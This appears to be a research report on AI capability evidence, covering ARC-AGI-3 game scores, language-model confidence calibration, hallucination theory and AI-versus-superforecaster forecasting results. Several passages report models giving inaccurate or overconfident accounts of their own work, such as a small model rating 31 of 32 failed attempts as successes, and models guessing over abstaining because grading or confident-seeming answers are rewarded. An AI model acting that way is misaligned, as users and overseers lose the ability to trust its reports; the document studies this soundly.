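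It is unclear how much of Astra's improvement came from keeping its private reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", its score still rose from 35.2% in the standard harness to 96.7% with OpenAI's settings. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to keep, this gain must come from other differences between the harnesses, such as how they handle earlier parts of the conversation.

People also had the advantage of seeing the screen as a picture, whereas the official test gave it to models as text. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of ls20 with the screen presented in different ways. Given the raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. Given an image, it finished in 12 to 24. When it also had a description of the layout and could run Python code, it finished in 6, compared with about 10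 for people. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference between failing and finishing is large.

The foundation disagrees that trouble reading the screen held models back, and points out that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% from the same text. But the Duke harness let the model analyse its history with code, which can pick out shapes that are hard to see in a list of 4,096 numbers. So some of the very low scores in spring 2026 probably reflected trouble reading the screen more than poor judgement. Later models have largely overcome this, since Astra reached 62.7% in the standard harness.

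### Rules written out as code

The successful models mostly write down an explicit description of the game and then plan with it. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. In a game with sliding mechanisms, one of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identify the mechanisms by colour. Its other notes covered positions, rules it had confirmed and plans it had not finished.

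Astra got further when it could run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where patrols would move. It used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. The foundation treats results obtained with code separately, as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

Other teams built this method into the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and try out plans inside it before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because the team reran games on which the model scored below 80% with more reasoning and kept the better result.

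The method also works with a smaller open model on a single graphics card. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that uses short bursts of actions to test its ideas about a game. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

The model forms a hypothesis, tests it, writes it down and calculates from it, which is close to the opposite of intuition. The run with reasoning set to "none" doesn't show that Astra could play at a glance, because a model can still work things out in its visible replies. That run cost more than the one with maximum reasoning, which would be odd if the model had been acting on first impressions.

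Recognition probably still plays a part. Before testing anything, a player needs some idea of which block it controls and whether a shrinking bar is a timer or decoration. Good first guesses save actions, and Astra used few. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program for the older grid puzzles that similarly divides the work between recognition and testing, without a neural network. Hand-written pattern-matchers suggest which rules to try, and a search combines and tests them. With this crude recognition and a lot of checking, the program solved 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles, far fewer than the best models do.

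First guesses are also unreliable in an unfamiliar game. Banwait wrote a program to guess each object's role from a single screen, and on games he had not used in building it, its success rate was between 6% and 50%. He therefore had his system treat every guess as a hypothesis and find the action that would test it with the least effort. Klein's fire commanders did something similar when they imagined how an option would play out before acting on it, but they had ten years of firefighting experience to draw on.

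People probably reasoned explicitly too, since a typical attempt lasted over seven minutes. The action score can't distinguish a player who sees the answer immediately from one who works it out over several pages of reasoning. It is better evidence of discernment than of intuition, because a player who wastes no moves has found out which features of the screen matter and which guesses need checking. Even so, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that similar sequences of moves do not show that people and models formed the same abstractions.

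### What the games leave out

In every ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One careful experiment can therefore establish a rule permanently, which suits a player that writes rules as code. Each game also has a definite goal, and the screen changes only when the player acts. The foundation says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world and that Astra's score does not prove it has general intelligence.

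*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests like these may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Results on the older format give this some support, because a network so small that it is unlikely to be a general reasoner scored relatively well. According to Faisal, the network had only 76 million adjustable numbers and was trained from scratch, yet it scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winning system scored on the private test.

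The score also doesn't account for practice before the test, although Chollet's definition does. Developers have had 25 public games to study since March 2026, and could generate many more for training, as the foundation thinks happened with the grid puzzles. The hidden games were designed to be different, which makes direct memorisation unlikely. But outsiders can't be sure what is unfamiliar to a model if they can't inspect its training data, and if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the action count wouldn't show it. Many of the testers had presumably played video games for years, and the baseline doesn't adjust for that either.

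## Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

GPT-6 Astra did well in unfamiliar games partly because it tested its guesses before relying on them. People who use models similarly need to know which answers to doubt, because relying on unchecked answers is risky but checking every one takes too long. In several recent tests, models stated higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but the percentages were too high, especially on hard problems.

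### Where a confidence figure comes from

The most direct way to estimate a language model's confidence is to use the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. If, on a multiple-choice question, it gives 0.6 to the letter A and 0.2 in total to B, C and D, rescaling these to add up to 1 makes its confidence in A 75%.

The probability a model gives its answer is a less reliable measure of confidence on open questions, because that probability is split among the many ways to word the same fact. It also fails when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while testing 11 models for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

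Examiners can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even when the developer keeps the token probabilities private. The model generates this figure the same way it generates other text, so it may partly be imitating how people talk about confidence. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61% from reasoning models. Even so, for the three models that allowed a comparison, stated percentages were about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better.

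Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", ten attempts produced only the answers 2 and 3, although the correct answer is 1.

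*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models stated higher confidence in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, stated confidence was close to 0 when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

### Temperature scaling and early language models

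In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much more overconfident. They recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling. A network computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of an option = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all options

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Researchers correct the network by picking the T that gives the best probabilities on examples held back from training. If two options have scores of 3 and 0, the first gets a probability of 95% when T is 1 and 82% when T is 2. The first option still has the higher probability, so accuracy doesn't change.

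Temperature scaling lowers an overconfident network's confidence in every answer, but, like any adjustment to Ada's constant 70%, it can't identify which answers are most likely to be wrong. A temperature that suits one set of questions may also be wrong for another.

Early results on language models were encouraging. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers, according to a summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). GPT-4 was also well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after its first stage of training, which taught it to predict text. Its calibration got worse after OpenAI trained it further with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens rewarded behaviour. Michael and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that this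 training will teach a model to sound confident if the people who rate its answers prefer confident ones.

### Why models invent facts

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect hallucinations after the first stage of training, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

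The argument concerns facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose half of the facts of this kind in the training data appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing then implies that about half of the facts in new text from the same source will be missing from the training data. To predict such text well, a model has to give about half of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous. If it generates text using the same probabilities, about half of its statements about people's lunches will be false.

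With n training documents, the result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

The last two terms are usually tiny. Here, a model is "calibrated" if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. This differs from the calibration of stated confidence. A model could invent a birthday and then correctly give it about a 0.3% chance of being right.

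Kalai and Vempala say their result does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies to models that are still calibrated, meaning that they predict text faithfully, and later training can reduce falsehoods by making models somewhat less calibrated. The result also doesn't explain why models invent the titles of books and articles, since most real titles appear many times in the training data, or why they make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules.

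The bound also depends on assumptions about the unseen statements, for instance that they are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about their probabilities, the bound guarantees nothing once the training data is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The bound also does not predict the exact rate for a real model. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to turn the bound into an equation, but the coefficients varied widely with the model and the data.

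Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare producing a true answer with the simpler task of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The examiner marks a statement as valid if the model would produce it with a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible falsehoods). The more mistakes this method makes, the more falsehoods the model must generate:

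error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is less than 1%. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been through the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But Kalai and colleagues note that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could look up the answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

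### Why further training doesn't stop the guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Under such grading, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a better expected score than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

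Their follow-up article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it higher.

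The argument proves that guessing raises scores on such tests, but not that the tests are the main reason models guess. To show that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Raters who prefer confident answers could also lead models to guess. This behaviour can clearly change, since models "can abstain when uncertain", as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* puts it.

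### Confidence in finished answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions and kept them private. A quarter were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter required precise calculation, and another asked for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time choosing one of four options and stating the probability that it was right.

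One volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and a minute for each.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

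Two of the 15 models had better Brier scores than the volunteer, but only by 0.002. The models' scores typically varied by 0.006 to 0.012 from one run to the next, so those two effectively tied with the volunteer. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

The volunteer may have been the best judge of which answers to trust. Someone who gave their overall success rate as their confidence on every question would score that rate times their failure rate, which is 0.208 for the volunteer, 0.182 for Opus and 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Varying confidence from question to question cut this score by half for the volunteer, 44% for Opus and 28% for Gemini. The models tied with the volunteer because they got more answers right. But one volunteer can't represent people in general, and a quarter of the questions were obvious guesses.

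Models look worse when they have to find the evidence themselves. Luis Sánchez, of the company Toryx, gave six leading models a collection of invented financial documents (Sánchez, 2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*). Each question required linking facts from several places, such as a fund's current value and the clause limiting how much it may invest in one company. Each model answered all 41 questions three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection.

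With the whole collection, accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%. The models gave a numerical confidence for 167 of their wrong answers. They rated their confidence at 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of these (72%), and below 50 for only 15.

The share of wrong answers given with a confidence of 80 or more depends heavily on the grading. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%. The models also had to give an answer, and Sánchez did not score declining to answer as a separate outcome.

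The share also combines models that differ widely. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more to 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98, but only 81% were right, so it was almost useless for deciding which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 gave a confidence of 90 or more less often. When it did, its confidence averaged 93.5, and 89% of the answers were right.

### Predicting success in advance

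A model about to spend hours on a problem needs to estimate its chances of success before it has an answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested whether a model can do this with open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with web search, computation and several copies running in parallel.

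Eight of the conjectures turned out to have been settled before the model gave its probabilities, and five were badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87, and the researchers had the proofs checked by computer. Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
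|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 (10%) |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every problem a 50% chance of success. Giving every problem a 10.3% chance, the actual success rate, would have scored about 0.09 (0.103 × 0.897). This second comparison shows how far off the probabilities were, but it isn't a fair target because nobody knew the success rate in advance.

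The model's probabilities helped in choosing which problem to try, whereas a constant estimate of 10.3% would not. Their AUROC was 0.714, so solved problems tended to have higher stated chances than unsolved ones. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. Dividing every probability by six would have brought the average close to the true success rate without changing how the problems ranked.

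The ranking result is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and some of the solved problems were too closely related to be independent tests. The overconfidence is much clearer, but the way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates it, because anyone who picks the most promising items from a large pool tends to pick those whose chances they have overestimated. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly complete proof. They did not ask mathematicians to estimate their own chances on the same problems.

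Models show a similar pattern on computer tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three open models to estimate their chances of success before doing jobs such as configuring a server through typed commands. GLM-5.2, the largest, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. Of the two small models, Tmax-9B overestimated by 22 to 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

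On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated its chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate may have reflected how routine the task looked more than the model's ability.

Small models were also worse at telling afterwards whether they had succeeded. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful, although only one was.

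### How people compare

People are often overconfident too. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Across their tests, the 11 models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct.

To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that their guess would be within a given number of years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real probability from official life tables. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average, but the true figure was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the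 true figure was 92%.

The pattern can arise without vanity or wishful thinking, because confidence that tracks difficulty only loosely will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier. On this test, the correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. All the models in the study are now more than a year old.

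Fewer studies put the same questions to people and models. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked 502 Americans, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard to predict the winners of American football games. After each week's predictions, the participants and both chatbots estimated how many they had got right. People were right 60.6% of the time and estimated 58.7%, so on average they were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT was right 66.4% of the time and estimated 67.1%. Bard was right 56.7% of the time and estimated 65.7%.

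Individual people made large errors that cancel out in the averages. A typical person's estimate was 15.7 percentage points away from their actual success rate that week, compared with 9.4 for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Bard. Much of this error is luck, because with about 14 games a week, even someone who knew they had exactly a 60% chance of success on each game would be off by about 10 points on average.

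ChatGPT's estimates hardly changed from week to week, while people's varied a great deal. Its advantage may therefore have come from consistency, as with Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians, rather than from insight into particular predictions.

Other comparisons favour people. *GRACE* (2025) found that six models were often badly calibrated relative to well-informed humans. In particular, they gave confident wrong answers when they had few clues. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models' confidence changed less with task difficulty than people's did, and was only weakly related to accuracy.

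Cash and colleagues suggest a reason for such differences. People can notice how easily an answer came to mind or how much they struggled to recall it. A language model presumably has no such experience, but it can learn from its training data which kinds of question tend to be hard. That would fit Qwen3.5-9B's 88% estimate for a task it never completed. But a model's token probabilities carry some information about its uncertainty, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on the kind of question.

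None of these studies compares the frontier models of late 2026 with a large group of people, so it is unclear whether models or people are better calibrated now. The most recent evidence comes from only one person, the volunteer who nearly tied with two models from earlier in the year.

### Training models to state honest confidence

If training rewards only right answers, a model gains nothing by stating its confidence honestly. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

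reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the Brier score makes the expected reward highest when q equals p, where the reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right.

The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, the same response scores zero, while an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence scores 0.25 on average.

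Damani and colleagues reported that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question the training did not cover. However, they worked with small models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense noted a lack of published calibration results, which makes it hard to tell how widely the leading developers use such methods.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that models were less overconfident on hard tasks when asked for their answer and their confidence in separate steps. It also reports that adding details such as age, race or gender to the prompt lowered the models' stated confidence even when their accuracy stayed the same.

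### Do models decline when they should?

Kalai and colleagues tested this for their *Nature* article by asking four models from 2025 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. They first asked the questions without mentioning how they would score the answers. They then added a check in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The table gives the share of questions with each result, calculated from the published scores.

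| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

Without the check, three of the models rarely declined to answer, even though GPT-5 and Grok 4 were wrong nearly as often as they were right. The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its right answers by 7. These models therefore had usable information about which answers were doubtful but mostly didn't use it without the check. The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out.

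The researchers then told the models how they would score each answer. The models declined more often as the credit for declining rose, but not often enough. In one version, declining earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, so a model should have answered only if it had more than a 75% chance of being right. Without the check, fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give were right, so every model would have scored higher by declining every question.

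More reasoning does not necessarily solve this. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark AbstentionBench found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. But in ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had better Brier scores with standard or high reasoning than with low reasoning. The two tests measure different things, since a model can state a low probability and still answer.

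Telling a model how serious a mistake would be makes the test fair, but people rarely do this when they ask a question. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for usually does little harm, while a wrong guess about how many people a lift can hold could be dangerous. In ordinary use, a model has to estimate both how likely it is to be wrong and how serious the mistake would be.

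## Can models forecast events as well as expert people?

In forecasting, a model estimates the probability of an event before the outcome is known. For example, a question posted on a website in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. No model could answer from memory, because the answer was not in any training data. The evidence on such questions usually conflicts, and a forecaster has to decide which parts matter and how much doubt remains. Once the date has passed, examiners can compare the stated probabilities with what happened, for instance with the Brier score.

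This tests discernment more than intuition, because the best systems search and reason at length before they answer.

### How a forecasting system works

*FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the forecasting website Metaculus compares language models by running each one in the same simple harness. The software searches the news and gives the model a summary, the question, and the exact rules for settling it. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then states a probability. It does this five times, and the software combines the five forecasts.

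Extra reasoning improves models' forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting.

More elaborate systems divide the research into sub-questions. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes one such system, built by the company Cassi. For a question about whether a government will fall by June, the sub-questions might include whether a coalition partner is threatening to leave and when the next confidence vote is due. The system searches for answers and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then draft forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. If a prediction market covers the same question and its price differs greatly from the forecast, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

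A forecasting system can do well with a simple design. In January 2026, Cassi's system tied with one from xAI that gave the model Grok search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good harness improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but can't make a weak model as good as the best.

Developers disagree about whether the final probabilities need correcting. Cassi found that current models were already broadly well calibrated, while most winners of Metaculus's bot contests adjust their forecasts afterwards and limit how extreme they can be.

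Much of the systems' strength comes from the amount of research they can do. The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes how the company's agent read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He used to think machines would struggle because they lack a feel for how things tend to go. He now thinks people often rely on that feel because a full analysis would take too long, and that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

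### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute uses its ForecastBench benchmark to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each round has 500 yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and are often about single events.

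The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters took part in one round. Today's systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the Institute adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, the adjustment is

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the same questions

A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. In *The Copier Line* (2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data, the writer Dominus calculates an adjusted score of −0.0173 for the superforecasters. Their Brier score was 0.0830 on the 57 market questions settled so far, and the market's was 0.1003. Cassi's best entry had an adjusted score of −0.0220.

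The Institute then converts these figures to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the questions so far. As harder questions were added, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable.

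In January 2026, the superforecasters still led the best systems by 0.017 Brier points, a gap the systems would close in about a year at their recent rate of progress. Bastani and colleagues expected the systems to catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems the figure was 14% to 16%, so a small human lead over them is quite possible. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

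Finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none, particularly with few questions. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally, so each of the superforecasters' 57 settled market questions counts about nine times as much as each of their 521 dataset questions. The Institute says the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

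### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. It pays ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It picks the bots using separate questions that the professionals don't answer, so a bot can't get into the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

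For a yes/no question,

score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score −22. Zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
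| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four contests and then nearly caught up with the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so two equally good teams would nearly always differ by at least that much. The p-value also implies a margin of error wide enough that either team could be ahead by about 6 points.

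Better models and better harnesses both seem to have contributed. Nearly all the leading bot makers who answered a spring survey used GPT-5.4, which didn't exist a year earlier. Metaculus's own simple bots had usually placed in the top ten, but in spring the best of them came 18th out of 173.

Individually, people still do better than bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. One likely reason the teams were nevertheless nearly level is that the professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each already had some of the benefit of teamwork. Combining their forecasts then added less than it did for the bots, which worked separately.

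The spring professionals also beat the bots on 64% of the questions, more than luck would easily explain. But their wins were mostly small and some of their losses were large, so their average lead was close to zero.

In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, Metaculus's public contest. Such rankings are easy to misread because they depend heavily on which people the bots are compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring Cup, a simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd, which put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

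### Was ForecastBench fair to people?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, has made the most detailed case against the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although research had found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had to answer many questions in little time. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company uses at least 16 for even a basic job.

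These weaknesses probably lowered the human scores. But Metaculus's professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, and they were still only barely ahead in 2026. In July, Good Judgment had cited the Metaculus contests as evidence of a large human lead. People did have a large lead in the contests up to mid-2025, but Metaculus published the two close results later. All the Metaculus questions resolve within months, so the results don't show whether people are better at longer forecasts.

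A new human round may also be harder to interpret than the first. De Neufville points out that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so a 2026 contest between people and AI may compare people who use AI with AI alone.

Another objection is that the Institute tests many systems every two weeks, so one will eventually match the superforecasters by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who raised this in a survey. Early leads have disappeared. In March 2026 four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions, but by April three of them had fallen below. Chance is a weaker explanation for July, when systems from three companies were close to the superforecasters on the full benchmark and 17 entries were ahead of them on the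 preliminary table. Chance also can't explain Metaculus's results in the same way, because the bots qualified on separate questions.

Good Judgment also argues that dataset questions reward access to data more than judgement. A system that can download thirty years of temperatures has an advantage over a busy person. The Institute agrees that market questions are in some ways the better test and therefore considers Cassi's lead on them significant. Good Judgment replies that some market questions also depend mainly on data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

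Someone who needs a forecast will not care whether its accuracy comes from insight or thorough searching. But a good forecast of next month's temperature is weak evidence of discernment.

### Leaning on the market price

Prediction markets let people bet on events, so a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar suggests a chance of about 36%. ForecastBench shows entrants the price of each market question as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can score respectably by copying that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. The superforecasters also saw prices.

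Dominus tested whether entrants added anything to the market's judgement. It covered 527 entrants with at least 50 settled market questions each, and estimated how much luck in the choice of questions could have shifted each entrant's average. Of these, 442 did worse than the market by more than luck would explain. After a correction for running 527 tests, none did demonstrably better.

The correction is needed because some entrants with no real advantage will appear to beat the market by chance. About 90 entrants scored close enough to the market that they may have had no true advantage or disadvantage. Luck alone should make about two of them appear to beat it, and exactly two did: Cassi's entry from May 2026 and the superforecasters.

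Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The uncorrected p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument works for the superforecasters, who had always been the benchmark's human standard, but it is less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for doing well on largely the same questions.

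The test was also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. It compared entrants with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price they had been shown (Brier scores of 0.077 and 0.084). An entrant who copied the older price would have scored slightly worse than the market, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they saw. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than the older price, with no allowance for luck.

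The Institute also runs its own models on the same questions, with and without the price. These models lack the search tools of the competition systems. Without the price they typically scored 51.5 on the 100-point index, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but submitting it unchanged would have scored about 70.9. They departed from a forecast that was better than their own, which is a failure of discernment even though seeing the price raised their scores.

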